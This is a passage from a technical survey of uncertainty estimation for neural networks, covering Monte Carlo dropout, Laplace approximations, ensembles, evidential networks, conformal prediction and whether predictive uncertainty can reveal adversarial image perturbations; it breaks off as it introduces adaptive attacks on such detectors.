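Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network does not rely too much on any one unit. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In *Monte Carlo dropout* they leave it on, pass the same input through the network perhaps 50 times and average the outputs. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, credits Gal and Ghahramani with showing in 2016 that this is a form of variational inference, in which each random pattern of zeros gives one weight setting. A network already trained with dropout needs no further training, which helps explain the method's popularity.

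Its weakness is that the spread of the outputs depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. Suppose the straight line has a trained slope of 2. Dropout sets the slope to 0 with probability 0.1 and otherwise divides it by 0.9, which keeps the average at 2. At x = 10, the resulting variance is 44, whether the slope was trained on 10 or 1,000 points. The exact epistemic variance is 9.2 with 10 points and 0.1 with 1,000. A deep network can adapt more during training, and engineers can tune the rate, but nothing guarantees that the spread will match the epistemic uncertainty.

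*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) found calibration errors of 0.10 and 0.13 for uncorrected dropout intervals in two simulations. When the test data differed only mildly from the training data, the correlation between predicted variance and actual error was 0.42 for dropout and 0.04 for an ensemble of five separately trained networks, probably because the networks had all learned much the same function. Under a strong shift, the ensemble did better, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.45 for dropout.

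### The Laplace approximation

The *Laplace approximation* fits a normal distribution centred on the weights of an already trained network. The distribution's covariance matrix is the inverse of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small.

For the straight line, this gives the exact posterior. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 11.2 million weights, the Hessian has about 125 trillion entries and would take 500 terabytes to store. Engineers therefore simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the network's last layer. The last-layer version takes little compute and needs no retraining, but it treats the features from all earlier layers as certain. If those layers give an unfamiliar object the same features as a plastic bag, the uncertainty will be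 the same for both. Like mean-field inference, the method describes only one peak of the posterior.

### Comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples as a reference for methods that need less computation. In the table, agreement is the share of test images for which a method chooses the same label as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images, so 0 means identical predictions.

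| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |

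The ensemble was closer to the reference than mean-field inference was, although many researchers did not consider ensembles Bayesian. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout or the Laplace approximation.

In the last column, HMC, the closest approximation to the posterior, surprised the researchers by doing no better on corrupted images than an ordinary network and worse than all the approximations that need less computation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the network receives as zero. The weights attached to them have no effect during training, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens a corner pixel at test time, each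 sampled network multiplies the pixel's value by a random weight. Ordinary training avoids this because regularisation, a penalty on large weights, pulls unused weights to zero.

The same thing happens with any linear combination of inputs that is always zero in the training data. HMC classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although HMC was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

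The prior implies that corner pixels matter as much as any others, which hardly anyone believes. One could still defend HMC, since training data with no lit corner pixels give no evidence of what such pixels mean. The researchers designed a prior with low variance in the directions that the training data do not cover, which made the Bayesian networks more robust.

### Newer benchmarks

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on natural shifts instead of artificial corruptions. The researchers trained networks to classify the sleep stages of rodents from electrical recordings. The training data came from ordinary mice from one source, and the tests used mice with a different genotype, recordings from other laboratories, and rats. The table gives results for one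 of the two network designs, and lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Log loss, familiar mice | Log loss, shifted data | AURC, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.054 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.054 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.052 |
| SGLD | 0.152 | 0.362 | 0.041 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.027 |

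Last-layer Laplace changed nothing, probably because the training set's roughly 3.6 million labelled four-second windows determined the last layer's weights almost exactly. Mean-field inference did worse than the ordinary network on familiar mice and somewhat better on shifted data. The ordinary network's loss on shifted data had a margin of error of ±0.15 across training runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. With the other design, the ensemble still had the lowest log loss on shifted data, but its lead was smaller. As in the 2021 comparison, averaging helped under shift even when it only crudely approximated the posterior.

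Rankings like these may not carry over to small data sets. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained six methods on random subsets of the same data. With 50 training points from a data set on the energy efficiency of buildings, Monte Carlo dropout was almost certainly better than an ensemble, but with 200 it was almost certainly worse. In *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), the same group found that a single training run can be very misleading. In the worst case, an ordinary network that predicted bicycle rentals, one run had only a 6% chance of scoring within 10% of the average over 50 runs.

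Sampling now takes much less computation than it did in 2021. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it takes about as long as ordinary training if it starts from trained networks. They cite a log loss of 0.26 for sampling on ResNet-18, against 0.30 for an ensemble, and an even larger gain on a vision transformer. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports weaker results on 30 sets of tabular data. The sampler behind the two earlier results improved on the ensemble it started from by less than 0.5%, and another sampler usually made the predictions worse. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions can still take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network, which is a serious obstacle for a car that must process many images a second.

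### Large pretrained models

Sampling all the weights of a model with billions of parameters is impractical for most users. They usually keep the pretrained weights fixed and apply Bayesian methods only to a small set of added parameters. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for this approach, includes versions of Laplace, dropout and variational inference for LoRA adapters.

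The best method seems to depend on the size of the shift. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compared a Laplace approximation added after training with a method that learns uncertainty during training. Laplace had the lower calibration error on familiar questions and under small shifts. Under large shifts, the method that learns uncertainty during training was best in three of four subject areas. In a study that Sommer and Rügamer cite, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3, a language model. The chance that a random unfamiliar input had a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one rose from 80% to 95%, but the model's loss on English text increased from 4.20 to 4.40.

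*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models for satellite images under simulated cloud cover. Replacing the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process roughly halved over-confidence under heavy cloud, while accuracy stayed similar. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence scores by one factor chosen on clear images, left one model's calibration error at 0.40.

All these methods treat most or all of the pretrained weights as certain, so they can estimate uncertainty about the adapter or the final layer, but not about what the model failed to learn in pretraining. For large vision networks, *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead centres the prior on the pretrained weights and lets them all vary. Its variational method had lower error rates and better uncertainty estimates than dropout, SGLD and Laplace.

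Sommer and Rügamer concede that the value of epistemic uncertainty is unclear when language models do open-ended writing, where a model may be sure that many continuations of a story are plausible. They see a stronger case for epistemic uncertainty when a language model chooses among fixed options, as in medical triage.

### Does a prior on weights mean anything?

In linear regression, a prior on the slope expresses a belief about the world. Beliefs about one weight among millions are much harder to form, so engineers mostly use a normal distribution centred on zero for convenience. In 2020, critics found apparent evidence against this choice when they got better predictions from a *cold posterior*, which is the posterior raised to a power greater than one so that it concentrates on the most probable weight values. This should not help if the prior and the model are right.

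Izmailov and colleagues replied that the effect came mainly from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. In their tests, the effect disappeared without it. The shape of the prior made little difference. On film reviews, log loss was 0.311 with a normal prior, 0.317 with a mixture of two normals and 0.304 with a heavier-tailed distribution. They argue that the prior that matters is the one over functions, which depends more on the network's architecture than on the distribution of the weights.

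That reply holds for inputs like the training data, where the observations outweigh the prior. It can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the corner pixels show, because the prior determines the prediction when the data do not. The critics' concern is therefore still justified for these inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most.

### What is a misspecified model's posterior worth?

Bayes' rule divides probability among the parameter values the model allows, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the true relationship is y = x + 0.1x² plus noise, and we fit a straight line to 1,000 normally distributed inputs. The curvature is barely visible near the data. At x = 10, the line predicts 10.1 with a standard deviation of 1.05, but the true average is 20, more than nine standard deviations away. More data would concentrate the probability on the best-fitting straight line, which would still be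 wrong at x = 10.

Defenders answer that neural networks are flexible enough to include a good solution. This is clearly true for the corrupted images, since ordinary training found weights that handled them much better. Bayesian inference failed there because it left some weights too uncertain, whereas a misspecified model fails by becoming too certain.

A flexible model can still make wrong assumptions about the noise. The regression formula assumes that the noise is independent between training points, so copying ten points 100 times would give the same variances as 1,000 real points, although the copies contain no new information. Video from a test car has a similar problem, since successive frames are nearly identical.

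### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated in practice?

The split into epistemic and aleatoric variance is exact for the straight line with known noise, but for a neural network it depends on the approximation. An ordinary network has only one weight setting, so its mutual information is zero and the entropy formula counts all its uncertainty as aleatoric. Last-layer Laplace leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers' weights, and mean-field inference can shrink the epistemic part tenfold, as in the example with two correlated weights.

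Sørensen and colleagues tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty against human judgement, using the recordings that two experts had labelled independently. Where the experts disagree, the signal is probably ambiguous, so aleatoric uncertainty should be high. But aleatoric uncertainty did not predict disagreement consistently better than total entropy, a simpler measure. Epistemic uncertainty was generally a worse predictor, as the theory implies, so the split may carry some information.

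Large models may make the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty even less reliable. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Kirsch (2025) in which implicit weight sharing made supposedly independent models behave like far fewer models, causing the measured epistemic uncertainty to collapse. A system that deferred to a human only when epistemic uncertainty was high would then rarely defer, even on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Total entropy is the safer trigger for deferral unless tests on the task show that the split works better.

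## What do ensembles, evidential networks and conformal prediction offer instead?

An engineer can estimate uncertainty without a posterior over weights. The simplest way is to correct the probabilities that an ordinary network gives. Ensembles train several networks and compare their predictions, while evidential networks train one network to output a distribution over probabilities. Conformal prediction turns the scores from any of these methods into sets of answers with guaranteed coverage.

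### Temperature scaling

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, the *logit* z(c). The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z(c)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T), summed over the classes k

*Temperature scaling* leaves the trained network unchanged and divides its logits by a positive number T, which is 1 during training. The engineer chooses the T that minimises log loss on held-out data. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Accuracy stays the same because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

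Guo and colleagues explain that networks need the correction because, once they classify almost all training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising their confidence. In one run, this late phase cut the test error from 29% to 27% but made the log loss on test images worse. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with a weight for every pair of classes, overfitted the held-out data and raised the calibration error to 25.5%. Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer networks are often better calibrated before correction.

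Temperature scaling mostly preserves the order of inputs by confidence, but can change it when there are three or more classes. At T = 1, logits of (1, 0, −10) give a top probability of 73%, and logits of (2, 0, 0) give 79%. At T = 2, the first input has the higher top probability, at 62% compared with 58%. The new order is not necessarily better, because the same T is used for all inputs.

The larger problem is high confidence far from the training data. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyses what happens as an input moves away from the origin in a straight line. The input eventually enters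 a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logits change at constant rates, and unless two classes have identical rates, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The network's confidence therefore approaches 100% in almost every direction.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 1 per unit of distance. The confidence is 88% at distance 2 and 99.9999998% at distance 20. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers these figures to 73% and 99.995%. It only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence.

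Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues still found that networks gave confident answers on noise and on unrelated images. They reduced this confidence by also training on noise images. They perturbed these images to make the network as confident as possible, then penalized that confidence during training.

### Deep ensembles

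*Deep ensembles* require little more than repeating ordinary training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give this procedure:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, as the training loss.
2. Train M networks (five by default) on the full training set. Each starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order.
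3. Average the probabilities that the networks give for each new input.

An optional step adds FGSM adversarial examples to the training data to smooth the predictions. The researchers also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The variance of the ensemble is

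average of the variances + variance of the means

The first term is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part, which measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose five networks predict stopping distances of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 m, each with a variance of 4. The total variance is 4 + 2 = 6. If they instead predict 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 m, the total rises to 4 + 50 = 54, although the average prediction is still 40 m and each network's variance is still 4.

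An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as a single network, in both training and use. Some ensembles reduce this by sharing parts of the network, but their members then tend to make similar predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that the members of BatchEnsemble, which share most of their weights, compute nearly the same function. Rabanser avoids the extra training runs by comparing the predictions of one network at several points during its training.

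### Are deep ensembles approximately Bayesian?

The average in step 3 has the same form as the approximation to the posterior predictive distribution, but its weight settings come from separate training runs and not from the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the available models is true and gradually selects it. An ensemble combines models, which can work better when none of them is true.

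Wilson and Izmailov (2020) disagree in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They argue that the essence of the Bayesian approach is averaging over parameter settings, and that an accurate average does not require samples from the posterior. Many samples around one peak of the posterior may give similar predictions, so each adds little to the average. Five training runs usually end at five different peaks, so they can represent the posterior's variety better than a method that describes one peak in detail.

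*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a deep ensemble need not match the Bayesian posterior. The ensemble weights each minimum of the loss by the probability that training from a random starting point leads to it, and these weights can differ from the posterior's. Suppose the posterior gives two minima weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but half of all starting points lead to each. If the networks at those minima give "pedestrian" probabilities of 90% and 10% respectively, the posterior predictive probability is 82%. The ensemble's average approaches 50% as networks are added, so a larger ensemble does not correct the error.

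D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, fix this by adding a term to the training updates that pushes the networks apart. With the right term, the ensemble converges to the posterior as the number of networks goes to infinity.

Fixing the theoretical weaknesses of ensembles seems to matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Wild and colleagues compared ordinary ensembles with two theoretically better versions, one with added noise and one with both noise and repulsion between members. None was consistently best on eight regression data sets, which they attribute to the small number of networks. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 ensemble members, 16 members ended up alone in a minimum, where repulsion had no effect and the noise was too weak to move them elsewhere.

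Adding members to an ordinary ensemble does not bring it closer to the posterior the way drawing more samples does for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But with a fixed, practical number of networks, an ensemble can still approximate the posterior's predictions better than some other methods, as it did against mean-field inference in the 2021 comparison on CIFAR-10.

### What does disagreement measure?

It is less clear that disagreement between ensemble members should be called epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this disagreement depends on the settings of the training algorithm. If the data leave some direction in weight space undetermined, training never changes the weights in that direction, and the members differ there only because their starting weights did. One example is the weight on a corner pixel that is black in every training image.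 If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prior has one of 1, the ensemble's variance when that pixel is brightened is 100 times smaller than the Bayesian variance. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights would quadruple the ensemble's variance without any change in the data or in anyone's beliefs.

Disagreement between ensemble members can also vanish. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) examines the collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models, an effect Kirsch described. If each member behaves like an average of k independent smaller models, the variance between members is 1/k of the variance between the smaller models, so with k = 100 the standard deviation falls to a tenth. The disagreement is still present inside each network, and the paper recovers some of it by splitting large vision models into sub-models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually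 Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar collapse in ordinary-sized networks for graphs (data made of nodes and links). The members had different weights but gave almost the same predictions.

Low disagreement among an ensemble's networks is weak evidence that an input is familiar. High disagreement is more informative, since at least some of the networks must be wrong.

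### Evidential networks

An *evidential network* estimates epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. For each input it outputs a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, use the standard construction. The network outputs an amount of evidence e(c) ≥ 0 for each class, and then

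α(c) = e(c) + 1

S = Σ α(c)

predicted probability of class c = α(c)/S

The *strength* S is meant to measure how much the network has learned about inputs of this kind. With three classes and no evidence, α is (1, 1, 1), S is 3, and each class has a predicted probability of one third. With 99 units of evidence for every class, α is (100, 100, 100) and S is 300. The predicted probabilities are still one third each, but the standard deviation of each falls from 0.24 to 0.03, so the output now represents a well-established three-way tie rather than ignorance.

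The criticism is that training does not push the network toward the right strength S. Sournac and colleagues start from the loss −log(α(y)/S), where y is the true label. For an input with α = (8, 1, 1) and the first class as the true label, the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22. It is the same for α = (80, 10, 10), although S is ten times larger. This loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it cannot determine S. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a similar 2022 result that models with different epistemic uncertainty can have identical losses.

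Another common loss averages the log loss over the whole Dirichlet distribution. This one does depend on S, but it favours larger values. Suppose the true class probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%. The expected loss is 0.755 for α = (8, 1, 1) and 0.649 for (80, 10, 10), and it approaches 0.639 as S goes to infinity. A network therefore gets the best score by reporting no epistemic uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that the minimum of such losses is always a distribution concentrated on a single point.

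Engineers counteract this with a penalty. Sournac and colleagues penalise evidence for the wrong classes, which does favour one strength over another. However, the resulting strength depends on the weight the engineer gives the penalty, not on the amount of data. If ten similar training examples have labels in the ratio 8:1:1, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives a strength of 13, and for 100 examples in the same ratio it gives 103. The evidential loss is an average over examples, so its minimum is the same in both cases.

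In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to regression and counts. They conclude that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is relative, not absolute. It might still rank inputs, but a value of 0.3 has no meaning by itself.

One reply is that the theory does not describe what trained networks do. Despite its sceptical title, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) argues that the earlier critiques are purely theoretical and do not sufficiently explain how evidential deep learning behaves in practice. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* still uses the method as a heuristic, on the grounds that penalising low entropy and stopping training early keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. Sournac and colleagues add that evidential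 uncertainty often ranks inputs well, which is all that selective prediction needs.

That last reply is weaker than it looks, because Sournac and colleagues use the entropy of the predicted probabilities α(c)/S as their score for selective prediction. This entropy stays the same if every α(c), and therefore S, is ten times as large. Good results with this score are evidence for the way they train the network, but not for S as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

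Evidential networks also tend to be over-confident on inputs far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two remedies. *Prior networks* train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they depend on how well those examples resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. *Posterior networks* instead estimate how common an input's features were in the training data, and assign less evidence when those features were rare.

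### Split conformal prediction

All the methods so far output probabilities that may be wrong. *Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee that holds even if they are. Its output is a prediction set, and the most common version, *split* conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train any model on one part of the data and set n other labelled examples aside for calibration.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly, such as 1 minus the model's probability for y.
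3. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
4. For a target coverage t, let k be (n + 1) · t, rounded up. The threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score.
5. For a new input x, output every label whose score is at most q.

Papers usually write the target as 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate.

Suppose the nine calibration scores, in order, are

0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.27, 0.41, 0.70, 0.85

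For a target of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.70, and the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. The clear image from the first section, at 96% pedestrian, 3% cyclist and 1% road sign, gets the set {pedestrian}. The foggy image, at 40%, 35% and 25%, gets {pedestrian, cyclist}. Raising the target to 90% raises q to 0.85 and lowers the minimum probability to 15%, so the foggy image gets all three labels.

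For a target of 95%, k is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine scores, so the procedure has to output every label for every image. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration examples, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999.

The guarantee is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ t

and it requires only that the calibration examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The proof takes a few lines. Add the score of the new input's true label to the nine calibration scores. By exchangeability, and ignoring ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The set contains the true label exactly when the rank is 8 or lower, which has a probability of 8/10. The argument doesn't mention the model, so the guarantee holds for a terrible one too, though its sets will be large.

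The probability in the guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration examples, so the long-run coverage for one particular set can differ from 80%. The standard deviation of that coverage across sets is 12 percentage points with nine examples and 1.3 points with 999.

For numerical predictions, the score can be the absolute error, and the prediction set is the model's estimate plus or minus q. This interval is equally wide on a dry road and on wet leaves. *Conformalized quantile regression*, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe, instead starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile for each input, then adjusts both using the calibration data.

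Exchangeability fails if engineers calibrate a car's camera in summer and drivers use it in winter. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes two extensions. One gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, but it requires an estimate of how much the frequency of each kind of input has changed. The other, *adaptive conformal inference*, adjusts the procedure as the true answers arrive. An attacker who alters the new input but not the calibration data also breaks exchangeability.

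### Average coverage and coverage on a subgroup

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of a car's images come from daytime and 10% from night. If the prediction sets contain the true label for 94% of the daytime images and 54% of the night ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%. The system meets a 90% target even though its sets miss the true label for 46% of night images.

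Rare classes have the same problem. If 1% of images show a pedestrian, a system that never includes "pedestrian" in its prediction sets can still have 99% coverage.

An engineer who knows which groups matter can calibrate a separate threshold for each one. The coverage guarantee then holds within each group, but every group needs enough calibration examples, and the system has to choose a threshold without knowing the true label. To guarantee coverage for pedestrians, for example, it would apply the pedestrian threshold when deciding whether to include the label "pedestrian", which it can do because the threshold depends on the candidate label.

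Coverage is also a different goal from minimising expected loss. A prediction set may omit "pedestrian" even when the probability of a pedestrian is 2%, which is high enough that the car in the earlier example should brake. A planner that receives only the set doesn't have that probability, so it can't use it to decide whether to brake.

### How the methods compare

Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles high for both calibration and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. They rate variational inference, sampling and Monte Carlo dropout medium, and last-layer Laplace low for detection. Some single networks match ensembles at detection in only one pass by measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Most of these ratings rest on benchmarks from before 2025 that used different networks and data sets. Ensembles also lead by less when the individual networks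 are well calibrated.

The newer evidence supports ensembles when training data are plentiful, as in the 2026 sleep-stage benchmark, where an ensemble had the lowest log loss on shifted data. The evidence is much less clear when data are scarce. With 200 training points from a concrete-strength data set, Zhan and colleagues estimated a 45% probability that dropout was better than an ensemble, so they could not tell which was better. On simulated data, the ensemble was better with 30 points and dropout was better from 50 points on. Measured coverage was also unreliable. With 50 training points, the coverage of 90% intervals had a standard deviation between training sets of about 5 percentage points for dropout and 17 for SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights from the last phase of training.

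In the table, M is the number of networks in an ensemble and S is the number of sampled weight settings. Resource use is relative to one ordinary network.

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | What it measures | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus held-out data | 1 | Total uncertainty | New inputs resemble the held-out data | Same accuracy as before |
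| Deep ensemble | M | M | Total uncertainty and disagreement | Separate runs find different solutions | None |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | Total uncertainty and strength of evidence | The penalty produces a sensible strength | None |
| Split conformal prediction | 1, plus calibration data | About 1 | A set of plausible answers | Exchangeability | Average coverage of at least t |
| Gaussian process | Grows with the cube of the data | Grows with the data | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty | The kernel and noise model are right | Exact posterior for normal noise |
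| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Extremely high | S | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty | The prior and model are right | Exact posterior with unlimited samples |
| SGLD | About 1 or more | S | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty | As above, and small steps | None at practical step sizes |
| Mean-field variational inference | About 2 | S | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty | As above, and independent weights | None on the distance from the posterior |
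| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | S | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty | The dropout rate suits the data | None |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus the Hessian | About 1 | Epistemic uncertainty about the last layer | Earlier layers are right, and the posterior has one normal peak | Exact only for linear models with normal noise |

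## Does high uncertainty give adversarial inputs away?

The methods described so far should all give high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and adversarial examples are unfamiliar because no camera would produce them. Around 2017, several researchers therefore hoped that when an attack made a network give a wrong answer, its uncertainty would be high, so the system could defer to a human.

### The argument from the data manifold

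Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all images. Researchers picture this part as a thin curved surface, the *data manifold*. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, argue that moving along this surface changes what an image shows, for example from a 3 to an 8. An adversarial perturbation changes the model's prediction but not what a person sees, so they reason that it must push the image off the surface. There are no training data there, so models that fit the training data equally well should give different predictions, and epistemic uncertainty should rise.

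Feinman and colleagues knew that this would not expose every attack. An altered image may end up near the training images of the wrong class but far from any decision boundary, where the model's uncertainty is likely to be low.

The argument also has a gap, because an image can be off the manifold but still close to it. In the earlier Gaussian process example, where the variance was 1 − ρ², a slightly altered image whose correlation with the original was 0.99 would have a variance of only 0.02.

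### Early positive results

Feinman and colleagues ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured the variance of the predicted probabilities. They built a detector by combining this variance with an estimate of how densely training images of the predicted class fill the region around the input. They scored the detector by its *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal or noisy one. Guessing would score 50%. Their detector scored 93% on MNIST, 86% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on photographs of house numbers.

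In one of their tests, however, uncertainty rarely rose. They used two versions of an iterative attack similar to PGD. Uncertainty rose for 83% of CIFAR-10 images when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4% when it continued well past that point. The combined detector still scored 95% on the longer attack, probably because the density estimate fell for 99% of the images.

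Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four kinds of approximate Bayesian neural network on MNIST, using only FGSM. Accuracy fell quickly, but predictive entropy and mutual information rose, much as they did under random noise.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, tested detection on larger photographs of cats and dogs. Mutual information had an AUC of 66–73% against two iterative attacks, which seemed to support using epistemic uncertainty. Predictive entropy had an AUC of 5–7%, so the network was usually more certain about attacked images than about the others.

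### Why a strong attack lowers uncertainty

Smith and Gal explain the low entropy by what the attack optimises. Lowering the probability of the true label beyond a certain point means raising the probability of a wrong one. With two classes, the entropy changes like this:

| Stage of the attack | Probability of the true label | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 95% | 0.29 |
| Decision boundary | 50% | 1.00 |
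| Past the boundary | 5% | 0.29 |
| Far past the boundary | 0.1% | 0.01 |

An attack that stops at the boundary produces a very uncertain prediction, but one that keeps raising the loss can end with a more certain prediction than the original. Mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, so it is at most 0.01 bits in the last row. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector can therefore get past it by running a standard attack for long enough. FGSM often does not get that far in its single step, which may be why Rawat and colleagues saw uncertainty rise.

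### Would an exact posterior resist attacks?

One could blame these failures on dropout, which approximates the posterior crudely. Smith and Gal found meaningless images that their dropout network classified with confidence, and a small ensemble of such networks removed some of these blind spots. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, went further and proved that an idealised Bayesian network resists attacks that rely on gradients. The proof has three steps:

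1. With unlimited data, every sufficiently large, fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold. The loss is flat along the manifold, so any gradient must point away from it.
2. If a network's loss rises in some direction off the manifold, another network fits the data equally well and has a loss that falls at the same rate in that direction. Under an uninformative prior, both have the same posterior weight.
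3. The two gradients cancel. The average gradient is zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow.

Suppose two networks each give the true label a 95% probability, with a logit 3 above that of the only other class. A corner pixel that is black in all the training data has a weight of +6 in the first network and −6 in the second. The average gradient for that pixel is zero. If the attacker brightens it fully anyway, the true label's probability becomes 99.99% in the first network and 5% in the second, for an average of 52%. The average still favors the true label, but with more uncertainty, as the early researchers had hoped.

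The theorem covers only gradients at points on the manifold, so the average gradient need not be zero after a random step away from it. Carbone and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks never reach the limit and that there is no rigorous way to tell how close they are to it. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the theory to Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks, and reports experiments showing robustness to attacks that do not use gradients.

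The 2020 experiments seemed to confirm the theory. With perturbations limited to ε = 0.1, a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) classified 96% of MNIST images correctly under FGSM attacks and 97% under PGD, but only 85% under random noise of the same size. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished. But attacks that weren't working properly could also produce this result, since a good search for the worst perturbation should reduce accuracy at least as much as noise does.

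### Attackers who know about the detector

An *adaptive attack* is designed to defeat a specific defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks on ten detectors, including the dropout and density methods of Feinman and colleagues.

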